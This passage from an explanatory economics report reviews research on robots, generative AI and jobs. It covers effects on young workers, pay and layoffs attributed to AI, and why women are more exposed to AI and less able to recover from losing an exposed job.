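The national effect is smaller, since people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods and from the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, or about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. With some 120,000 robots added over the period, that comes to about 400,000 jobs. They estimate that imports from China reduced local employment about two and a half times as much as robots did.

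The local figures are more reliable than the national ones. To estimate the national loss from the local figures, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to assume how areas trade with one another, that a robot does the work of three people, and that it cuts the cost of a task by 30%. Different assumptions would give a different national loss.

The most serious objection to the local figures is that other problems in car-making towns in those years could be mistaken for effects of robots. The car industry's share of local jobs accounts for 67% of the differences in exposure between areas. When Acemoglu and Restrepo separated the car industry from the rest, they estimated employment losses of 0.46 points for robots in car-making and 0.37 for robots elsewhere, a difference small enough to be chance. Areas with high exposure had also shown no unusual trend in jobs or pay between 1970 and 1990.

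Some of the lost jobs may have come back at lower pay. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the effect of robots on employment was about 40% smaller and the effect on wages about 40% larger. They suggest that wages kept falling in the affected areas until some employers began hiring again.

Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, but they did not change its total employment. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, 2021) applied much the same method to 402 German areas between 1994 and 2014, using social security records that follow workers from job to job. Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs and came with about 2 new jobs elsewhere, mostly in firms that provide services such as IT, cleaning or security to other businesses.

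German plants that adopted robots tended to keep their existing workers and move them to new tasks, often better-paid ones. They also tended to hire fewer young people, who went into services instead or, in growing numbers, to university. Factory job losses were larger in areas with weaker unions, which suggests labour protections affected how firms used the machines. High demand for German cars abroad may also have helped, since the gains that offset these losses came mainly from robots in the car industry.

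In the German study, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain in services is clearly different from zero by the more cautious of the two methods Dauth and colleagues use to calculate uncertainty. But their finding that total employment did not fall agrees with a cross-country study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, which found that robots raised productivity without reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers lost ground.

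### Robots, women and the pay gap

Women also lost jobs to robots, but fewer than men did. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's main comparison, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the employment rate by 0.57 percentage points among men and 0.34 among women. Men lost jobs mainly in manufacturing and women mainly outside it, which is consistent with women bearing much of the knock-on job loss in local services.

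Lerch (2025), in *From Blue- to Steel-Collar Jobs*, found a wider difference, estimating that robots lowered employment by 3.7 percentage points among men and 1.6 among women between 1993 and 2014. He also estimates that non-white workers lost more than white workers. These losses are several times what Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates would imply for a similar period, so the ranking of the groups is more reliable than the size of their losses.

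The gap in employment between men and women narrowed because men's employment fell more, which few people would count as progress for women. The pay gap also narrowed because men's wages fell more than women's. Each additional robot per thousand workers reduced the gender wage gap by about 0.35%, according to *The uneven labor market impact of industrial robots* (2025), an American Economic Association article on Lerch's research.

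Robots do not always favour women in this relative sense. In ten high-income countries between 1982 and 2005, software and robots together appear to have reduced demand for female workers, especially in manufacturing, and raised demand for male workers, especially in services. These results may differ from Lerch's because they include software, which affects office work as well as factories, and because women in factories often did routine work that machines could copy. Automation's effect on the gap between women and men therefore depends on which tasks the machines do and who did them before.

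### What it cost the workers themselves

Regional averages can't show what happened to individual workers who lost their jobs, but the Netherlands has records that follow each person. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) combines these records with data on how much each private firm outside finance spent on automation between 2000 and 2016. Firms tend to spend little in most years and a great deal in one, so the study could compare workers' earnings before and after a large outlay with those of workers whose employers were not automating at the time.

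After a burst of automation, workers who were already at the firm became more likely to leave. Over five years they lost a total of 9% of one year's earnings because of days without work, according to the final version of the study (2025). For someone on €35,000 a year, that is about €3,150. An earlier version, *Automatic Reaction* by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, found that rates of pay changed little and that benefits made up only part of the lost income. Older workers, those with mid-level education and those in small firms lost the most.

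The loss of 9% of a year's earnings is an average over everyone at the firm, including people who kept their jobs and lost nothing. In a hypothetical case where automation forced out one worker in ten and nobody else lost any earnings, those who left would have lost an average of 90% of a year's earnings.

German records show that robots hardly changed the average earnings of manufacturing workers. Those who stayed at their plant earned more as they moved into new tasks, but those whom robots forced to change plant or industry, or to leave manufacturing, lost significant earnings and did not easily recover. Workers with similar skills therefore ended up with very different earnings depending on whether their employer kept them.

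Bessen and colleagues found that the effects of automation were more gradual than those of a mass layoff and that far fewer workers lost their jobs, both at individual firms and in the workforce as a whole. In *Firm-Level Automation*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) found that firms that automated added jobs and revenue faster than other firms, although their hiring slowed markedly around the time they automated. A firm's official job count could therefore rise while some of its older staff were out of work.

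### How much of this applies to AI

The studies agree most on which workers lose out. When a machine takes over a job, workers who have done it for years and have to leave their employer do much worse than those who stay or those who have not yet started work. The loss can also last. Former telephone operators were still worse off ten years later, when the local labour market for young women had long since adjusted. If AI follows the same pattern, total employment could recover while many displaced workers remain worse off.

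AI may not follow the same pattern by sex as robots did. Robots spread fastest in industries that required physical strength, while AI is better suited to office work. In the AEA article, Lerch expects that women might be more exposed to AI than men.

The speed of automation is harder to judge. Inventors had developed mechanical telephone switching by the 1880s, but AT&T did not begin to adopt it until the late 1910s and took most of the century to finish (Feigenbaum and Gross 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). Each city, however, switched almost overnight. Feigenbaum and Gross think that most automation today will come more slowly than it did in those cities, leaving people more time to choose other careers.

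However, clerks displaced by AI may have fewer options than the operators did. Many American cities kept their manual exchanges for years after others had converted, and some displaced operators moved away. AI software is on sale everywhere at once, so a clerk cannot move to a place where employers do not have it. Whether AI spreads faster in practice depends on how long employers take to reorganise their work around it. The need to reorganise work delayed AT&T for decades.

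The larger difference is that generative AI can do more kinds of work than mechanical switching, which did one task and removed jobs amounting to about 2% of young women's employment. Women who would have been operators could become typists and secretaries because no machine was yet doing that work. Generative AI can write, answer calls and keep records, so it affects both the modern equivalent of switchboard work and several of the office jobs that once took in the women who lost out. Restaurant and care jobs remain, but evidence from the 1930s indicates that women who moved from the switchboard to waiting on tables earned less. Even in that period, when other office jobs were available, employment did not recover in places where the Depression had left employers with too few customers.

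## What generative AI has done to jobs and pay so far

Economists who have studied the four years since ChatGPT's release have found no sign of large job losses across the whole workforce. They disagree about whether AI has made it harder for young people to find work in occupations exposed to it, and about whether official statistics are precise enough to show a moderate loss spread over many occupations. There is less evidence on pay than on jobs.

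### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of harm comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers with more than 26 million workers in total. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the full-time staff of a fixed set of ADP's client firms, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, measured by how many of an occupation's tasks people could do in half the time with a language model. They then compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

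Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. With data to July 2025, the same calculation gave 15%. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a fall of 13%, but that figure came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing it with the 19% exaggerates how fast the gap has grown.

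Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%, so a general slump in those occupations can't explain the fall in employment among young workers.

The shortfall hardly shows in the totals. Employment rose about 6% across the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), people aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in its version of the ADP sample. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups, where growth trailed by 21 percentage points. The missing jobs are therefore about 0.9% of all employment in the sample (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21). Even if AI caused all of them, the loss could easily be too small to show up in a survey of the whole workforce.

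Young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen mainly because employers are hiring fewer juniors. Since 2022 the rates at which people join and leave firms have both fallen, at all ages and levels of exposure. Departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, which suggests that firms are not dismissing young people from exposed jobs in large numbers, while a gap in hiring opened up between the two groups. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (2026), by Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, similarly traces the decline mainly to fewer people going straight into a job from outside the workforce, and finds that the effect on overall unemployment has so far been slight. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research on unemployment claims in California that found tentative signs of more layoffs among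 exposed workers with degrees.

The effect on jobs also seems to depend on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. An occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure had employment growth about 10 points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, and the effect shrank with each older age group. In occupations where people mostly work with the model, employment was flat or rising. They suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from practice, which would hurt recent graduates most. However, the link between textbook knowledge and weak hiring fades once they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

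*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports a similar decline in government records that link employers to their workers. In the 20% of industry-and-state combinations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from lower hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the young workforce used to calculate it had shrunk.

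Another Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that employment among graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI was initially 5 percentage points lower and their earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The teenagers who became waitresses after telephone exchanges were automated also moved into lower-paid work.

### Studies that find little effect

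Household surveys cover people at all kinds of employers, and most studies based on them have found no large effects on employment. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, a Brookings study done with the Budget Lab at Yale University, examined the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the jobs at greatest risk, but they found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable. Later work by the Budget Lab, summarised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, adjusted for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations and still found no link between exposure to AI and total employment.

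Recent graduates as a group don't seem to have suffered either. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at US unemployment in June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates look for work. The rate among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the conclusion.

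These results are compatible with the Census Bureau's findings on exposed degrees. Losses among graduates in a few subjects can be hidden in an average across all subjects, and a graduate who takes a worse-paid job does not count as unemployed.

Surveys and payroll records sometimes disagree about the same group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their payroll results with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations trailed the least exposed fifth by about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the survey. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagreed mostly in education, health and public administration, where the survey showed much faster growth in exposed jobs. The Census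 Bureau changed how it weights the survey during this period, which may explain part of the difference. ADP's payroll sample also has a larger share of large firms than the economy as a whole. The decline among young office workers is probably real, but 19% is likely too high for young workers nationwide.

The most detailed evidence that generative AI has had little effect on pay and hours comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of chatbot use to government records of pay and hours. It compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after the technology arrived, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1% in either direction. A revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), could rule out only effects larger than 2%. Its main survey covered 25,000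 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, from office clerks to software developers, and the pay records run to December 2024. Even daily users earned no more and worked no fewer hours than they would have otherwise.

One possible reason is that users in the Danish data saved about 3% of their time on average, and 85% of them spent that time on other tasks in the same job.

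Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of young people in exposed occupations has declined in Denmark, as it has in the United States. But it declined no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline in junior jobs, but it has limits. About 40% of workers whose employers did not encourage chatbots had used them at work anyway, so the comparison is partly between two groups of users. Firms might also hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they have adopted it. And the data end before most firms had AI agents.

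American research on individual firms has found the opposite. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that did not, while senior employment barely changed. The researchers identified adopters from job adverts that mention AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard question how well this method captures the use of general tools such as chatbots, which staff can use without special skills.

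### How large a loss could go unseen

A null result, where a study finds no clear effect, may mean that nothing happened or that the data were too noisy to show it. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) calculates how large a job loss American household surveys could have missed.

They began with how much people use AI at work. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI, and they reported that it saved them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours. An hour of work with AI therefore saves a bit over a third of an hour. Meng and Chen then asked what would happen if employers turned all the time saved into a smaller workforce, a case they call full conversion. Their model is

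change in log employment = −q × (share of the occupation's work time done with AI)

where q measures how strongly employment responds. Under full conversion q is about 0.36. If people in some occupation did 20% of their work with AI (an invented figure), full conversion would lower log employment by 0.36 × 0.20, or 0.072, which is about 7% of the jobs.

Meng and Chen then estimated the largest q that the survey data allow. They repeated the Budget Lab's comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations and took the most pessimistic end of its margin of error, which corresponds to a q of 0.39. That is above the benchmark of 0.36, so the data cannot rule out that employers have turned every hour saved into fewer jobs. A second comparison, modelled on work by Chandar, gave 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

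If employers turned all the time AI saves into job cuts, the country would need between 1.4% and 2.2% fewer workers, before counting any new jobs that AI creates. A loss of that size would be serious for the people affected, and the surveys could still miss it. But on the same assumptions, the surveys rule out a loss much larger than the share of working time AI saves, so they are good evidence that AI has not already eliminated a large share of office jobs.

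The calculation sets a limit on the loss but does not estimate how many jobs have gone. It also assumes that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure and that every occupation responds in the same way. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they made some of their choices after they knew the results. More data would help, but perhaps not soon. In another comparison, of 686 occupations, the standard error would have to shrink by 51–64% before full conversion could be ruled out. Heavier use of AI would make a loss easier to detect, because there would be more time savings to convert.

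### Interest rates, the pandemic and other explanations

The main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring is the rise in American interest rates that began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When borrowing is expensive, firms hire less, which most affects people looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for one other difference between the two groups at a time. The margins of error below are calculated from their standard errors.

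| What the estimate allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (points) | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three together | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make no difference in this test. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Tucker used a different method and estimated that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the fall in young people's employment.

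Controlling for education makes a far bigger difference, halving the gap. What this means depends on why graduates' jobs are doing badly. If the pandemic damaged students' education, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason unrelated to AI, the smaller gap is the better guide to AI's effect. If AI is the reason, because it is good at the work graduates learn to do, controlling for education removes part of the effect being measured. The data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

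The timing also fits the AI explanation poorly. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic boom, between 2018–19 and mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, which reversed that gain and left them about 17 points below where they started. Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised any work around it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* notes that, with the fullest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier ones.

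The best argument against attributing the gap to the end of the pandemic boom or to interest rates is that it kept growing. A reversal of the boom should have ended in late 2022, when AI-exposed occupations were back at their old level relative to the others. Interest rates later stabilised and then fell, yet young people in exposed jobs were still losing ground in mid-2026.

The same thing has happened before, however, without AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, applied today's exposure scores to the periods after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Young people's employment in exposed industries fell relative to older workers' by about 15% in the first period and 18% in the second, compared with 16% in the recent period. Juniors in office work seem to lose out whenever jobs are scarce. But in both earlier periods older workers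 in the exposed industries lost jobs too. This time their employment has held steady or risen slightly, and there has been no recession.

Rodgers and Kassens, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, think the main problem is a "low-hire, low-fire" economy in which firms keep their staff and hire few new people. Their *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* examines several causes together, including weaker overall demand for labour, the loss of factory jobs and growing demand for AI skills. The trade news site CIO Dive reports that they linked about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to the demand for AI skills. They think AI matters because employers now expect more of beginners.

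The Brookings review *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems too cautious about the decline in junior jobs, which both payroll and government records show. Its caution about the cause is fair, because AI probably explains some of the shortfall since 2024 but nobody yet knows how much.

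### Pay

Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that average base pay followed much the same course in occupations exposed and unexposed to AI, for young and old workers alike. Because average pay can rise when a firm stops hiring juniors, they also looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Among young recruits, starting pay had no clear relation to exposure. These figures leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs.

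Employers rarely cut salaries, so weaker demand for labour may take years to show up in pay. Freelancers agree a new price for each job and have less protection. In a review of research on online freelancing, Wang and colleagues report that AI has generally reduced demand or earnings for work such as writing and translation.

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger effect. It uses 5 million job adverts from 2018 to 2024 to test whether advertised wages fell more after ChatGPT's release in neighbourhoods whose 2018 jobs were more exposed to generative AI. In 2023, advertised wages were about 17.5% lower for each standard deviation of exposure. The 2024 gap was about 10%, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

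There are several reasons to doubt that AI alone caused the 17.5% fall in 2023. The figures are average advertised wages in each neighbourhood, so they can fall when the mix of vacancies changes, even if nobody takes a pay cut. Wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods had also been falling since 2021, when the Chinese government was tightening its control of technology companies. He and colleagues allowed for that, for the pandemic and for the property slump, and the result held. But a second method, based on the nationwide growth of AI-related jobs, failed its own check because the neighbourhoods it compared were already following different trends. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and Chinese companies opened their own chatbots to the public only during 2023, the year of the fall.

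*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) estimates that real wage growth in occupations heavily exposed to AI declined by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the asset manager Apollo, compared 321 occupations using Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. They found the largest effect, 24.3%, among service workers. A loss that large within about two years suggests that something besides AI was happening in those occupations, and the payroll records show no comparable loss.

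The labour share in American business, a much broader measure, has also fallen, to its lowest level since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. In the task model, automation lowers the labour share, so the fall could reflect AI's effect on pay, but it does not establish that effect.

Labour's share of income began falling long before generative AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes the growth in capital's share as a long-running trend. Weaker unions and firms with more power to set prices could each have contributed. Part of the decline may also be due to accounting, because the series compares pay with output before subtracting depreciation, which goes to replacing equipment. Data centres are expensive and their chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, so the building boom raises depreciation and can lower labour's share even if AI takes over no tasks.

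If AI were already doing a great deal of people's work at a much lower cost, the economy should be getting more output from the same labour and capital. As of its August 2026 update, the Lab had found no break in productivity measured this way. AI could still be lowering the labour share if, like the so-so technologies of the task model, it replaces people without cutting costs much.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

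Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, records the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of all those announced, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, Newsweek). Technology companies made many of the earlier announcements, and in November 2026 consumer goods makers and insurers also cited AI.

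These are employers' own explanations, and employers have a reason to prefer AI, since it makes layoffs look modern and efficient to investors, whereas blaming falling sales makes a company look weak. In a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by the careers site Resume.org, 59% admitted to stressing AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". The figure appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis of a bill on layoff notices. Managers who stress AI have not necessarily invented its role, so the survey does not mean that 59% of the claims are false. But a rise in the count is hard to interpret, because employers may be automating more or may simply have learned that the explanation is well received.

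Challenger also counts announced cuts, which a company may never complete or might have made anyway. AI may also be an indirect reason for cuts, for instance when a firm reduces staff to pay for data centres.

Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs try to estimate job losses from AI without relying on employers' statements. In mid-2026 they put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month, down from 16,000 two months before, according to *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Over a year that would come to about 132,000 jobs, close to Challenger's total. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because Goldman's estimate is net of the jobs AI creates and Challenger's is a gross count. Both numbers are small beside the 7.4 million workers whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted as displaced between 2023 and 2025.

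Challenger's count also misses cuts that employers make quietly or attribute to something else. Since 2025, New York has asked employers to state on mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part, and in the first year none said it had. Some firms may be unsure what counts, and others may prefer not to tell the state or their remaining staff. The largest omission is reduced hiring, because a firm that stops recruiting junior staff has no layoff to announce. Most of the fall in young people's employment in the payroll records appears to have happened this way.

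## Why women's jobs are more exposed and harder to replace

In most countries, occupational segregation leaves women more exposed to generative AI than men. Researchers have measured this difference in well over a hundred countries. They know less about how losing an exposed job affects women, because most of the evidence comes from earlier layoffs unrelated to AI.

### How the ILO scores occupations

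The most often quoted figures come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency, which published its current index in 2025 with Poland's National Research Institute. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ILO's researchers built the index. The international classification of occupations does not list tasks in much detail, so they started from Polish data that divide occupations into 29,753 tasks. They asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a representative sample of 2,861 tasks, and experts reviewed and adjusted the answers. The researchers then trained a model on the adjusted answers to predict a score for every task, and combined the task scores into one score for each occupation.

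To compare women with men, researchers combine these scores with employment figures:

women's exposure = sum over occupations of (share of employed women who work in the occupation) × (the occupation's score)

Murugan and colleagues calculated exposure in the same way for women and men in 138 countries and found women more exposed in 126 of them. In the Philippines, women score 0.30, about a third higher than men's 0.22. A woman and a man in the same occupation get the same score, so the gap comes entirely from women and men working in different occupations. Differences between women's and men's shares of white-collar jobs account for half of the variation in the gap across countries, and adding sales jobs raises that to 88%.

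The ILO estimates that the jobs at highest risk of automation make up 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's in high-income countries, according to ITPro's *Women are three times more likely to lose jobs to AI*. Worldwide, the figures are 4.7% and 2.4%, according to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025). More than nine in ten employed women in high-income countries work in other jobs, and the ILO's researchers expect AI to change most exposed jobs without eliminating them.

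In March 2026 the ILO published starker figures, rating 29% of female-dominated occupations as exposed to generative AI, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones. In the highest-risk categories, the figures were 16% and 3%. These percentages count occupations rather than workers, so a rare occupation counts as much as general office clerk. People Matters, a news site for human resources managers, reports that the ILO brief covered 82 female-dominated occupations, 89 male-dominated ones and 266 mixed ones. That puts about 13 female-dominated occupations and about 3 male-dominated ones in the highest-risk categories. The 2025 figures are a better guide to how many women could be affected.

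The brief also found women more exposed than men in 88% of the countries it analysed, close to the 91% that Murugan and colleagues found using the same occupation scores. India and Pakistan are among the exceptions, because more women there work in farming and household businesses. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026) found that even among upper-caste graduates in India, women score 0.21 standard deviations below men on exposure, because many of the women teach or work in health. This protects them from automation, but it also keeps them out of jobs in which AI might make them more productive.

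### Why some studies find no gap

The OECD's finding that women and men are about equally exposed seems to contradict the ILO's, but the two measure exposure differently. The OECD used 2022 data from 22 countries to measure how much the abilities an occupation requires overlap with those of AI in general. IT professionals, chief executives, and science and engineering professionals score highest, and women hold under 35% of the jobs in each of these groups. Clerical jobs also score high, and women hold most of them, though few require a degree. Men's large share of the highest-scoring jobs and women's large share of clerical jobs roughly cancel out in the average.

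In Australia, men hold 43.7% of the jobs in the most exposed fifth and almost 70% of those in the least exposed fifth, according to government figures reported in Women's Agenda's *AI could unwind our women's workforce participation rate*. The table divides the ten largest occupations in the most exposed fifth by type of work.

| Clerical and checkout jobs | Women's share | Professional and managerial jobs | Women's share |
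|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionists | 95% | Advertising and marketing professionals | 61% |
| General clerks | 84% | Contract, program and project administrators | 55% |
| Accounting clerks | 81% | Accountants | 52% |
| Checkout operators and office cashiers | 75% | Retail managers | 50% |
| Purchasing and supply logistics clerks | 44% | Software and application programmers | 17% |

Women hold at least three-quarters of the jobs in four of the five clerical and checkout occupations, and close to half in most of the professional ones. The OECD and the ILO therefore agree about clerical work, but they disagree about average exposure because the OECD's measure gives more weight to the exposure of higher-level jobs.

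A German study found a similar pattern. Sondergeld, Wrohlich and Redelings (2026), in *AI transformation potential impacts both men and women in the labor market*, used two AI models' ratings of how well generative AI could perform about 2,900 skills from American job adverts. They found no linear relation between an occupation's share of women and the share of its skills that AI could wholly or mostly take over. Construction, where most workers are men, and childcare, where most are women, both scored low, and many of the highest-scoring occupations were mixed. But about 23% of German women worked in occupations where AI could take over 60–70% of the skills, such as office and administrative work, compared with 12% of men. Software development scored highest, at 84%, but it employs only 2% of men and 0.6% of women.

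Exposure also depends on the kind of AI. *Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality* (Gardberg, Heyman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2021 records of about 2.5 million Swedish workers. Its exposure measure, like the OECD's, was based on human abilities, but it rated only what language models can do. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's average exposure was 0.55, 22% higher than men's 0.45. Comparing women and men with similar education, experience, industry and employer reduced the gap from 0.10 to under 0.04. Most of the reduction came from education and industry, so much of the difference arises before anyone applies for a particular job. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns) also found that women in the United States tend to work in more exposed occupations.

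Women are more exposed than men to generative AI but less exposed to robots. In *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), the American occupations with the fewest women score 1.11 standard deviations above the average for exposure to robotics, and those with the most women score 0.48 below it. The OECD says that men without degrees who drive, build or operate machines face a high risk from automation technologies taken together.

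### What exposure could mean for the pay gap

In Sweden, the more exposed occupations also paid better on average in 2021. Women earned 8.7% less than men overall, but 15.4% less than men in equally exposed occupations. Women's work in exposed jobs had kept the overall pay gap smaller, which is one reason they could lose ground if AI lowers pay in those jobs.

Gardberg and colleagues simulated AI changing wages by 3% a year for five years, with the effect on each occupation depending on its exposure and on how well AI complements its tasks. The pay gap would shrink by almost a fifth if AI raised wages in all occupations, and grow by almost a fifth if it lowered them in all occupations. In most of their scenarios, even modest wage falls in a small share of occupations widened the gap.

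The simulation calculates new wages for the 2021 workforce, assuming that nobody changes occupation and that employers' demand for workers doesn't respond to those wages. It shows that, with jobs divided between women and men as they are now, a rise or fall in women's pay would change the pay gap, but these assumptions mean it can't show whether AI will raise or lower women's pay.

### Who could recover from losing the job

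A worker with a high exposure score may be well placed to find another job. To account for this, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) presents an index of adaptive capacity for 356 occupations covering 96% of the American workforce. Manning and Aguirre, both of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, chose the index's four components because earlier research had linked each one to how well people recover from job loss.

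| Ingredient | How the index measures it | An earlier finding behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | The occupation's median wealth after unsecured debts, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles | Danish households that lost a job cut their spending by 30% of the lost income, and savings cushioned much of the rest |
| Transferable skills | How similar the occupation's skills are to those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones | A 10-point rise in transferability went with earnings losses 1–4% smaller |
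| Local job market | Workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation work | Displaced Swedish workers in sparsely populated areas lost more earnings |
| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over | Displaced Americans aged 55–64 were 16 points less likely to be re-employed than those aged 35–44 |

Manning and Aguirre expressed each ingredient in standard deviations from the workforce average, so that dollars and ages could go into one sum. They then averaged the four with equal weights, counting age as a minus, and ranked the results:

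adaptive capacity = percentile rank of (savings + skills + local market − age) / 4

The average worker in an occupation with a score of 14 is better placed to recover than 14% of American workers. The scores describe occupations, so they can't show how any one person would cope.

High exposure and high capacity tend to go together (the correlation is 0.5). Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in occupations in the lowest quarter for capacity. More than four-fifths of these 6.1 million are general office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries (1.7 million) or medical secretaries (831,000).

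Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a summary for Brookings, calculate that about 5.2 million of the 6.1 million, or 86%, are women. Goldman, Coan and Gallagher Robbins (2026), in *AI and Emerging Risks for Women Workers*, used a slightly longer list, the 15 highly exposed occupations with the lowest capacity to adapt. Their estimate, for the advocacy group National Partnership for Women & Families, is that women held 83% of those jobs, compared with 47% of all jobs.

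Secretaries and marketing managers have almost the same exposure to AI, at 59% and 60%, but secretaries have an adaptive capacity of 14 and marketing managers 100. If a typical worker from each occupation lost her job to an AI agent, the marketing manager could live on savings until a suitable offer came, and could probably use her skills in another industry. The secretary would be more likely to have to take the first job she found. Her closest alternatives, such as receptionist (58% exposed) or payroll clerk (50%), are also jobs that AI could partly take over.

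Individuals may do better or worse than their occupation's score suggests. Manning and colleagues give the example of two computer network architects, an occupation with a score of 99. One is 30, has worked in several industries and lives in San Francisco. The other is 56 and has spent their whole career at one small company in a smaller market. The index gives both the same score, but the older one would probably struggle far more.

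### How much the index can bear

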